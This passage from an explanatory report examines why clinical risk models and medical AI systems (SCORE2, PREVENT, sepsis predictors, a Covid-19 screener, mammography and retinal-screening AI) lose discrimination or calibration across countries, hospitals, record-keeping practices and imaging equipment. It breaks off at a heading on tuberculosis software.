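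For a 50-year-old male smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and moderately raised cholesterol, SCORE2 gives a ten-year risk of 5.9% in the low-risk region and 14.0% in the very high-risk region. The working group estimated that the risk is above 10% for 3.4% of men aged 40 to 69 in the low-risk region and 51% in the very high-risk region.

The model is least certain in the countries with the most heart disease. It depends on the β values being the same everywhere, and most of the cohorts came from low- and moderate-risk countries. In tests on 25 other cohorts, Lithuania and Russia, both in the very high-risk region, had the lowest c-statistics of the 15 countries (0.669 and 0.665, against 0.721 for the UK). That region also had no suitable data on the ratio of events to deaths, so the working group used the ratio for the high-risk region. The group compared rates with some national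 registries but otherwise checked calibration only in British patient records, because the other cohorts did not necessarily reflect current risk levels.

SCORE2 can also work outside Europe. In 57,409 Canadian adults, it had a c-statistic of 0.74 for women and 0.69 for men and was well calibrated overall, according to *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (2026), a study of three heart-risk models.

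### Recent tests of the American PREVENT equations

In 2023 the American Heart Association released the PREVENT equations to replace its 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimated risk. The new equations use data from 3.2 million American adults, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both sets of equations on 79,497 people from the Kailuan community in China, along with China-PAR, which Chinese researchers developed from Chinese cohorts. The table shows how many heart attacks and ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery) occurred for every 100 predicted.

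| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations (US) | 65 | 85 |
| China-PAR (China) | 82 | 52 |
| PREVENT (US) | 129 | 103 |

The three models ranked people by risk almost equally well, with c-statistics between 0.675 and 0.685 for men and between 0.735 and 0.738 for women. But one American model overestimated the risk of Chinese men, and its successor underestimated it. The Chinese model was the least accurate of the three for women, whose risk it overestimated. In another recent Chinese cohort, it had instead underestimated risk by 20% for men and 40% for women. Its data came from people who joined cohorts in 1998–2001, before large changes in Chinese diet, income and medical care. A model developed in the same country may therefore need correction as much as a foreign one.

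Li and colleagues recalibrated the models on 60% of the participants, and the predictions for the other 40% improved. Adjusting only the baseline risk would not have been enough for the Pooled Cohort Equations, because their calibration slope was about 0.65. The slope may be this low because strokes make up a larger share of cardiovascular disease in China than in Western countries, and risk factors contribute differently to strokes and heart attacks. The Kailuan participants were 80% men and came from a single community, so the recalibrated equations need testing elsewhere in China before anyone can treat them as valid nationwide.

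PREVENT's performance varies even within the United States. It was better calibrated than the older equations for patients of the Penn health system but less well calibrated for those of Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025). Acquah and colleagues, quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *New Research Adds to Growing Evidence on Use of PREVENT Equations* (2025), warn that PREVENT may misjudge an individual's risk even if it outperforms the older equations. They suggest considering a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries when a patient's risk is uncertain.

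*Independent external validation* compared PREVENT, SCORE2 and the British model QRISK3 on data from UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million volunteers. All three performed similarly and overestimated risk, particularly for older people. Research volunteers tend to be healthier than average, which is a more likely reason than national differences, since those cannot explain why a British model would overestimate the risk of British people. All three models may therefore perform better in an ordinary clinic than they did in this test.

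### A correction factor for kidney failure and separate models for head injury

The kidney failure risk equation estimates the chance that a patient with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. Its four-variable version uses age, sex, how fast the kidneys filter blood, and how much protein leaks into the urine. Its developers built it on Canadian patients. *Multinational Assessment of Accuracy of Equations for Predicting Risk of Kidney Failure* (Tangri, Grams, Levey and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 721,357 patients in 31 cohorts from more than 30 countries, of whom 23,829 developed kidney failure. The c-statistic was 0.90 at two years and 0.88 at five.

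Outside North America the equation often predicted too many cases. Tangri and colleagues added a factor that lowered the baseline risk there by 32.9% at two years and 16.5% at five. This raises the two-year S₀ from 0.975 to 0.9832, so a patient whose exponential term is 4 has a risk of 6.6% instead of 9.6%. The factor improved calibration in 12 of 15 cohorts outside North America at two years and in 10 of 13 at five. It did not improve calibration in the other three cohorts at each time point, which shows the weakness of using one factor for every country outside North America. The outcome also depends on doctors' decisions, because patients reach it only when they start dialysis or receive a transplant.

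Adjusting a model by a single factor can't repair it if the effects of the predictors themselves differ. The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators (2008), in *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, used data on 10,008 patients with head injuries, about three-quarters of them in low- and middle-income countries. Their basic models predict death within 14 days, and death or severe disability at six months, from age, the Glasgow coma score (a measure of consciousness), whether the pupils react to light, and any other major injuries. Age was the strongest predictor in high-income countries, while the coma score was the strongest in low- and middle-income countries. The collaborators therefore fitted a separate set of models for each group, which let every coefficient differ but required many outcomes from each group. Researchers who merge dozens of poorer countries into one model still assume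 that head-injury patients in all of them have similar prospects.

### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Delphi-2M, a much larger model, has the same difficulty. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung, Gaurav and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. It uses the type of neural network behind chatbots to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from the sequence of a person's diagnoses and the ages at which they occurred. The team trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, then ran it on the records of 1.9 million Danes without changing any of its parameters.

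The model's average AUROC (the c-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome) was about 0.76 for UK Biobank participants held out of training and about 0.67 in Denmark. Much of what the model learned about the order of diseases therefore carried over, but it ranked people clearly less well. Differences between the countries may not explain the whole drop, since tests that predict further ahead also give lower scores. An average AUROC also doesn't show whether predicted disease rates match Danish rates, which a health service would need to know before using the model to plan hospital beds.

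The source data were not typical of Britain either. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry et al., 2017) reports that only 5.5% of the people invited took part. At ages 70 to 74, death rates among participants were 46% lower for men and 56% lower for women than in the general population. A model that closely matches the disease rates of these volunteers can still underestimate the rates among other British people of the same age. The SCORE2 working group argues that healthy volunteers distort absolute risks much more than relative ones, which is why it took its baselines from national statistics. Delphi-2M would need a similar correction for each disease it predicts.

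### Separating case mix from changed predictor effects

A model's c-statistic can fall abroad even when the model is no worse, because the statistic also depends on the case mix, the make-up of the patient group by age, severity, other illnesses and similar traits. When patients resemble one another, their true risks are close together, and no model can rank them well.

Suppose the three groups in the first table have the same risks in the target country, but clinics there send everyone in the 40% group straight to a specialist. The remaining groups have risks of 10% and 20%, as predicted, but the c-statistic falls from 0.69 to 0.60. If it fell to 0.55 instead, case mix would explain the fall to 0.60, and the rest would need another explanation, such as a risk factor that matters less in the target country.

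Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that applied this reasoning to 104 cardiovascular models. The models' median c-statistic was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients gave 0.68, so case mix accounted for about a third of the loss. The new data came from clinical trials, whose entry rules make patients unusually alike, so the share could be smaller in an ordinary hospital. The rest of the loss could come from changed predictor effects, different measurements or overly optimistic original results.

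Debray, Vergouwe, Koffijberg and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose a three-step procedure that starts by measuring how similar the patients used to develop a model are to those used to validate it. Researchers combine both data sets and fit a "membership model", which estimates from a patient's predictors and outcome which data set the patient came from. A c-statistic near 0.5 for this model means that the groups are nearly indistinguishable. Researchers can also compare the average and spread of the risk model's scores. A lower average in the validation data suggests healthier patients, and a narrower spread suggests more uniform ones, for whom the risk model's c-statistic is likely to be lower.

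The second step is to measure discrimination and calibration in the new data, and the third is to interpret them in light of the first. Good results in a nearly identical group show only that the model's performance is reproducible, while those in a clearly different group are evidence that the model can transfer between settings. If the predictions are too high or too low on average but the calibration slope is close to 1, a new baseline may be enough. A slope far from 1 suggests that the predictor effects differ or that the developers overfitted the model to the original data, and they may have to re-estimate some β values.

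The procedure needs individual patient records from both countries to fit the membership model. Researchers who have only a published equation and the local records can still calculate local patients' scores and compare them with the published average and spread. The procedure also can't detect a difference in something neither country recorded. Steyerberg (2024), in *Validation and Trustworthiness of AI based Predictions*, lists seven ways settings differ, including how researchers select patients and how they measure predictors and outcomes. Two hospitals can have the same average age and blood pressure and still differ in all of these.

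### What an ethnicity term stands for

Some developers try to capture differences between populations by adding ethnicity to the model. QRISK3 includes it, and the Pooled Cohort Equations have separate versions for Black and white Americans. The ethnicity term is an average of whatever still differs between the groups after the model has accounted for its other inputs, not a measure of a cause of heart disease. The remaining differences might include poverty, diet, access to doctors, stress from discrimination, or inherited traits. Brindle and colleagues also suggest that risk factors missing from the models may explain why the same equation fits some ethnic groups better than others.

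The dispute is over whether models should use race as a stand-in for causes of risk that are hard to measure. The American Heart Association left race out of PREVENT and added measures of kidney function, with an optional index of neighbourhood deprivation. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* mentions the wish for a race-free model among the reasons for the change. Supporters of this choice argue that race is a social category, and that a model which uses it may treat the effects of disadvantage as a fixed trait of the patient. Those who would keep race argue that leaving it out may make risk estimates wrong for whole groups, so that some people get drugs they don't need and others miss drugs they do need.

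The evidence on PREVENT partly supports both sides. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* cites a test on more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, in which PREVENT performed well across groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* compares predicted with observed rates as a ratio, where 1 is a perfect match. The ratio was 0.84 for white Americans and 1.18 for Asian Americans. Within the Asian group, it ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asians and 1.06 for Filipinos to 1.29 for Chinese and 1.39 for Korean Americans. An "Asian" term in the model could correct the average but would still be wrong for most of these groups.

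The argument against including an ethnicity term is stronger when a model is used in another country. A British coefficient for South Asians compares people whose families moved to Britain with white people there. It gives no reliable estimate of risk for someone in Delhi, where diet, work, air and medical care all differ. SCORE2 was developed without data on ethnicity and relies on regional rates instead. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* describes an Asia-Pacific version, which sorts countries into four risk levels like the European one. This avoids applying a social category from one country in another, but it gives everyone in a country the same baseline, including migrants and minorities whose risk may be far from the national average.

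## Differences in clinical practice and record keeping

Hospital records show what doctors and nurses did as well as how ill their patients were. A record contains a blood result only if someone ordered the test, and a diagnosis only if someone wrote it down. Two countries with identical patients but different hospital routines would produce different records, so a model trained on one country's records could fail on the other's.

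### Admission, testing and coding

Admission rules determine which patients enter the data. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) compares four intensive care databases: AUMCdb from one Dutch hospital, HiRID from one Swiss hospital, MIMIC-IV from one American hospital, and eICU from 208 American hospitals. Surgical patients accounted for 72% of stays in AUMCdb and 19% in eICU. Among patients still in intensive care after 30 hours, 15.8% died there in AUMCdb and 5.5% in eICU.

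These gaps reflect the type of hospital as well as the country. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

Records also depend on what staff ask. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as being on hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians. Those who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. In a model that uses this variable, it partly reflects which clinician asked the question. More careful measurement in a new country can therefore make the model's predictions worse, because the variable no longer means what it meant in the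 training data.

Some developers define outcomes using billing codes, which staff add after the event and which depend on how a country pays its hospitals. Missing records can also make patients appear healthier than they are. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no sepsis in 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals and excluded those hospitals because their records were probably incomplete.

### How a model learns a habit

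Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood lactate test. Suppose a model's only input is whether this test has been ordered. In the table, 100 of every 1,000 patients at each hospital have sepsis, and the disease behaves the same way at all of them.

| Per 1,000 patients | Source hospital | Hospital that tests everyone | Hospital that tests nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients tested | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
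| Other patients tested | 45 of 900 | 900 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Predicted risk | 64% if tested, 2.3% if not | 64% for everyone | 2.3% for everyone |
| Predicted cases | 100 | 640 | 23 |
| c-statistic | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model looks excellent at the source hospital because it has learned when doctors there suspect sepsis, but it can't rank patients at all at the other two hospitals. It would be of little use even at the source hospital, since its alarm comes after a doctor has already suspected sepsis.

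Real models have dozens of inputs, but they can learn to do the same. Most patients have no result for a given test in a given hour, so developers fill the gap with an earlier or average value and often add a column that marks the value as missing. That column records staff decisions about testing. Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that if a hospital's sepsis protocol prescribes a fixed set of tests, a model may learn to detect the tests rather than the biology of sepsis.

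Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which researchers measured how much a model's performance depended on patient and hospital variables. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, it dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance.

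### What counts as sepsis

Sepsis is harder to count than death because no single test identifies it. The international definition, Sepsis-3, describes it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an abnormal response to infection. To find it in records, researchers look for a suspected infection close in time to a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. They infer that doctors suspected infection if the patient received antibiotics and had a sample of blood or another body fluid taken. A hospital that gives antibiotics more readily may therefore record more sepsis among the same patients. The SOFA score can also vary with clinical practice because it counts some treatments, such as drugs that raise blood pressure.

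Moor, Bennet and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning*, had to adapt this definition of sepsis to databases that recorded different things. HiRID contained no body-fluid samples and eICU very few, so for these two they counted repeated doses of antibiotics as a suspected infection. They compared this version with the original on databases that recorded both antibiotics and samples. In an older edition of MIMIC, the patients who met both versions made up 69% of those who met either. In the Dutch database the overlap was only 42%, because surgical patients often receive antibiotics to prevent an infection. Among non-surgical patients there, it was 78%.

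Such choices can change how common a disease appears to be. Moor and colleagues found sepsis in 17.1% of stays, while Rockenschaub and colleagues found it in 5.2%, although they used largely the same databases. Moor and colleagues excluded eICU hospitals that recorded sepsis in fewer than 15% of patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded only those that recorded no sepsis, and ignored antibiotic courses shorter than three days. A developer who mistook the gap between the two rates for a difference between countries, and adjusted a model's baseline risk to match, would be correcting for a difference in definitions.

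### Sepsis models across three countries

Moor and colleagues used 156,309 patient stays from five databases in the US, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Their neural network used vital signs and laboratory values to estimate every hour whether sepsis would begin within six hours. They excluded antibiotics, intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs from the inputs so that the model could not rely on a doctor having already started treatment. But they kept inputs recording whether and how often staff had taken each measurement, so the model could still learn testing habits.

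They trained a separate model on each of the four databases that shared most variables, and tested it on other patients from the same database. For the external test, they ran the models from the other three databases and used the highest of the three scores. The last two rows of the table use an alarm threshold low enough to catch 80% of septic patients.

| | Same database | Other databases |
|---|---|---|
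| Average AUROC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 39% | 29% |
| Median warning time | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

A doctor would have received about 2.4 false alarms for every correct one instead of 1.5, and would have had half as much time to act. Two of the four databases are American, so some of these tests were within one country.

Using the highest score worked at least as well as the best single foreign model, which a hospital could not have identified in advance. Training one model on all the foreign data together was no better. Hospitals could therefore share trained models while keeping patient records private. The final version of the study, published in 2023, also tested fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on local data. Fine-tuning on 10% of each target site's data raised the average external AUROC from 0.761 to 0.807, recovering about half of the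 loss.

Rockenschaub and colleagues added two outcomes, death and acute kidney injury. The largest loss was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch data and tested on eICU. Models trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best single-source model, but they often overestimated risk. The team also tried five training methods that reward a model for relying on patterns common to several hospitals, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. One of them raised the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it considerably in the other three databases.

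A model can also seem to transfer well when it doesn't. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but the second score was clearly worse than the 0.824 reached by a model trained on MIMIC-IV. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison wherever there are enough data.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of intensive care models and found that only 84 had tested a model at a new hospital. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half of cases. But 36 of the 84 studies used only MIMIC and eICU, two American datasets, so the average drop may be larger for models moved to another country.

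*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) took a sepsis model trained on American data (MIMIC-IV) and applied it, unchanged, to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive care units. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the model raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, compared with 0.25 in the American data.

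The two groups of patients received different care, with 43% on drugs to raise blood pressure in Berlin and 13% in MIMIC-IV. The researchers also name the timing of laboratory tests, delays in documentation and the missing-value columns as possible causes, but did not measure their separate effects. When they scored the model on predicting sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, its performance fell towards chance in Berlin but stayed well above chance on the American data, which suggests that it had learned patterns that were local or not specific to sepsis.

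### A British Covid-19 model in Vietnam

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, applied a Covid-19 screening model from Oxford to patients at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam. The model uses a patient's first vital signs and blood results to estimate whether they have the virus. The Vietnamese registry had only 14 of the 25 variables in the British records. It lacked the counts of individual types of white blood cell, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), albumin, two liver enzymes, average red-cell size and an estimate of kidney function. Some of these were not routine admission tests in Vietnam.

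Retraining the model on the 14 shared variables lowered its AUROC in Britain from 0.857–0.894 to 0.757–0.817. In Vietnam the retrained model was little better than chance, so the missing variables explain only part of the failure. The table gives the AUROC of several neural networks at each hospital.

| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, 14 variables | 0.577 | 0.515 |
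| British model, missing variables filled in from similar British patients | 0.590 | 0.522 |
| New model trained only on the hospital's own patients | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| British model fine-tuned on the hospital's own patients | 0.707 | 0.650 |

Fine-tuning used the first 20% of each hospital's patients, fewer than 400 people, and another 20% to set the threshold. It recovered more performance than any other method in Ho Chi Minh City, but in Hanoi it did no better than a model trained from scratch. Filling in the missing variables added little, perhaps because the filled-in values came from British patients.

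The British model's threshold also failed in Ho Chi Minh City. Yang and colleagues had set it to catch 85% of Covid-19 cases. It caught 91% there, but it also flagged 86% of the patients who didn't have the virus. About 75% of all patients there had Covid-19, and these figures imply that about 76% of flagged patients did, so a flag gave doctors almost no information.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the model's weaker performance in Vietnam to differences between the patients. The British data covered everyone admitted through emergency departments, while the Vietnamese data came from intensive care units where patients without Covid-19 usually had another serious infection. Covid-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from an injury such as a broken leg. The model might also have performed poorly in a British infectious-disease unit, so the result doesn't show how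 much of the drop in performance came from the change of country.

The Hanoi hospital often did not record which Covid-19 test a patient had received, so the team relied on written diagnoses in those cases. When they included only patients with a confirmed laboratory test, the AUROC was 0.492, much the same as before. One haemoglobin value was 11 g/L, which is implausibly low. Someone may have entered it in the wrong unit, since some laboratories report grams per decilitre and 11 g/dL would be only slightly below normal.

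### Treatment that lowers the predicted risk

As the earlier example of ventilation showed, a prognosis model learns the risk that remains after treatment. A difference in treatment can also reverse the model's ranking of patients. Suppose that 40% of patients with an infection and low blood pressure die without early treatment, and 15% die with it. Doctors in the source country treat all of these patients within an hour. They treat infected patients with normal blood pressure later, and 20% of those patients die. A model trained there will predict a lower risk for patients with low blood pressure, 15% against 20%.

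In a target country with too few staff to treat anybody early, the true risks are 40% and 20%. The model underestimates the first group's risk by more than half and ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Correcting the baseline risk does not fix this. If the groups are the same size, the hospital will see 60 deaths for every 35 predicted. Multiplying each prediction by 60/35 gives 26% and 34%, so the higher-risk group still appears safer.

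A developer could add treatment to the inputs, so that the model gives different risks depending on whether doctors treat a patient early. But the model may then use a doctor's decision to treat as a sign of illness, which is why Moor and colleagues left treatments out. The source data may also contain few untreated patients, and, as with ventilation, those few may be unusually frail.

Changes over time within one country are consistent with this effect. Van Calster and colleagues cite models of kidney injury built on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. By 2012 the rate of injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, the use of various medications had increased, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although they still ranked patients about as well as before. EuroSCORE also increasingly overestimated deaths after heart surgery. A model moved from a country with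 better treatment to one with worse treatment would tend to underestimate risk. A model can also make its own predictions wrong, because if doctors act on its warnings and save patients, fewer die than it predicted.

Evidence across countries is less direct. According to *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, the Covid-19 model that predicted too many deaths in the 24 cohorts described earlier predicted too few, on average, in poorer countries, though not by a statistically significant margin. Less access to treatment would produce this result, but so could differences in the patients, the timing or the variant of the virus.

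### An assistant adapted to Kenyan guidelines

Language models learn from text from many countries instead of one hospital's records, so their advice may be sound in general but wrong for a clinic where other diseases are common or national guidelines recommend another drug. Penda Health, a company that runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi, first built decision trees into its electronic records to remind staff about some common conditions, but these could not cover the variety of cases its clinicians saw. It then tried an early language-model assistant and later developed AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and was adapted to Kenyan guidelines.

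*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in Kenya. Based on ratings by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study didn't test an unadapted version of the tool, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from adapting it to Kenya. The raters also relied on the clinicians' own notes, so care could have looked better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes.

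## Differences in medical equipment

Hospitals with similar patients and identical routines can still produce different data because their scanners, cameras, stains or laboratory tests differ. Countries buy different brands of equipment and replace it at different times, so a model used abroad often receives images from devices missing from its training data.

### How equipment marks the data

Manufacturers choose the pixel size of their X-ray detectors. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) gives 70 micrometres for the breast X-ray (mammography) machines of Hologic and Siemens, and 100 micrometres for those of GE. A speck of calcium 0.3 mm wide, which can be an early sign of cancer, is therefore about four pixels across on a Hologic or Siemens machine and three on a GE machine. The machine's software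 then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast to suit human readers. Screening centres rarely keep the unprocessed images, so companies train their models on processed ones.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 machines in the UK. There were seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and a lower dose generally leaves more noise in the image. Some centres used their own processing settings. The characteristics of a set of UK images therefore depend on which centres supplied them and when.

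Laboratory results vary too. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, and British ones use micromoles per litre, so a result of 1.0 in the United States is 88 in Britain. A developer can convert units, but this doesn't remove every difference. Two common blood tests for heart damage measure different forms of the protein troponin. The upper limit of normal is 14 nanograms per litre for one and about 26 for the other, so a result of 20 is abnormal on the first and normal on the second. A model trained on results from one test would make errors on results from the other.

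A neural network comes to depend on image details specific to the equipment because training reinforces anything that reduces its error. If every training image has the same pixel size and sharpness, the network can learn to recognise a calcium speck by its width in pixels and the sharpness of its edge, and this will cause no errors on the training images that would lead to a correction.

Hickman and colleagues measured how much a network's performance depends on the maker of the imaging equipment, using networks that identify the quarter of women with the densest breasts. A network trained on Hologic images had an AUROC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56, little better than chance, on GE images. A network trained on GE images had an AUROC of 0.97 on GE images and below 0.7 on images from the other two makers. Five more networks trained on separate sets of Hologic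 images all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images, so the choice of training images does not explain the gap. The Hologic network did well on Siemens images even though the women in them were older and had denser breasts than the rest. This may be because Siemens and Hologic share a detector type and pixel size, but Hickman and colleagues could not separate the effect of the detector from that of the image processing.

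A network can also use the marks a machine leaves on its scans to predict disease. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, the network may learn to recognise that machine, much as the sepsis model in the earlier example learned which patients had been tested.

### Breast screening

A model may lose little accuracy in a new country if the equipment is similar. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared a Google model with radiologists' decisions in routine practice. The model's false-positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data. Its false-negative rate was lower by 9.4 points on American data and 2.7 points on British data. A version trained only on British mammograms and tested on American women still had a false-positive rate 3.5 points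 lower and a false-negative rate 8.1 points lower than the American radiologists.

Most of the advantage therefore carried over to the second country. But most of the images in both countries came from Hologic machines, so the women and the screening routines differed more than the equipment did.

Equipment can also differ within a country. Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, a commercial system by the British company Kheiron, on 55,916 breast-screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. Its developers had trained it on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the newer Hologic model used there. At the threshold the company had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was too low.

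The researchers gave the company a sample of local images to set a new threshold, which revealed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped at four of the five machines, each on a different date, and the image files showed that each jump followed a software upgrade on that machine. With the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The human readers' recall rate hardly changed, and Mackenzie and colleagues describe the change in the images as barely visible to the eye.

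The company had to supply a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. With these thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the first human reader's 5.4%, though Mia detected 277 of 303 cancers and the reader detected 261. Nobody knows which feature of the images caused the jump in recall. The Scottish files record a change from version 1.7 to 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues attribute the jump to version 1.10, which raised the dose for small breasts and changed how the edge of the breast appears.

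Sharma and Ng (2023), in a study by Mia's developers and British screening doctors, had concluded that the system works across screening programmes, equipment and places. The Scottish result does not contradict this when it comes to ranking cases. But a screening service also has to decide whom to recall, and the recall rate depends on the threshold.

Google's system later had a similar problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a newer version on 115,973 women from five British screening services. It recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer one. They then ran it at 12 London sites without letting its output affect care, using thresholds based on images from about 2016. In the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3%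 of women at the two services involved, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team raised the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The new machines only partly explained the high recall rates, since the readers had also become more cautious about recalling women and the mix of cases had changed.

A new threshold can't always restore the performance a model loses on different equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes of machine. The system scores each examination out of 100, and the company had licensed it for all three makes. The table compares a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each make.

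| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged, single threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers caught, single threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Cancers caught, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Cancers caught by radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

On Philips images, the separate threshold closed less than half of the gap between the system and the radiologists. The most likely explanation is that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, as an executive of the company told Blum and colleagues. The percentages are rough because there were only 35 cancers on the Philips machines. The team also set the thresholds on the same women it tested them on, which probably makes the separate thresholds look better than they would be in use.

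*Multi-vendor robustness analysis* shows the milder form of the problem. In that 2023 test, a single threshold caught 90.1% of cancers on one make of machine and 81.8% on another, although the AUROC was almost the same (0.93 and 0.92). A separate threshold for each make should be enough in this case.

No manufacturer's images score low with every AI system. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. All three ranked Philips images better than GE ones. Applying thresholds set on GE images to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Applying thresholds set on Philips images to GE images lowered false positives, but the systems also detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. A hospital therefore can't apply a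 correction worked out for one product to another.

These evaluations come from Britain, Switzerland and Sweden, and the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that most of the evidence is still European or North American. The review also includes Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Australian studies, but three of those four used existing images instead of following new patients.

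### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google trained a model, largely on American and Indian images, to grade the photographs within minutes.

Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics that were using a deep learning system to detect diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Its developers had set a strict image-quality threshold to avoid wrong answers. Most clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. Nurses had to refer patients with rejected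 images to a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even when the nurses could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared the patients would have to travel needlessly.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) then measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine clinics in Thailand's national screening programme. The model detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the same photographs. Specificity was about 95% for both. The model was therefore accurate with Thai patients and cameras when it produced a grade.

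This trial measured the model's accuracy only on patients who took part and received a grade. It could not have detected the problems that Beede and colleagues found, such as a lamp that nobody could switch off spoiling a photograph, or a nurse talking a patient out of joining. Their study, however, did not measure how often the grades were right. A health service needs both kinds of study, because a model that is 95% accurate but rejects a fifth of its images leaves many patients without a result.

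The model's results in India were even better. It screened more than 600,000 patients at 45 sites, and Brant and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of them. In the sample, the model caught 97.0% of severe cases, with a specificity of 96.4%. But some of the original training images came from India, so this is weaker evidence of transfer to a new country than the Thai trial.

### Tuberculosis software and its thresholds

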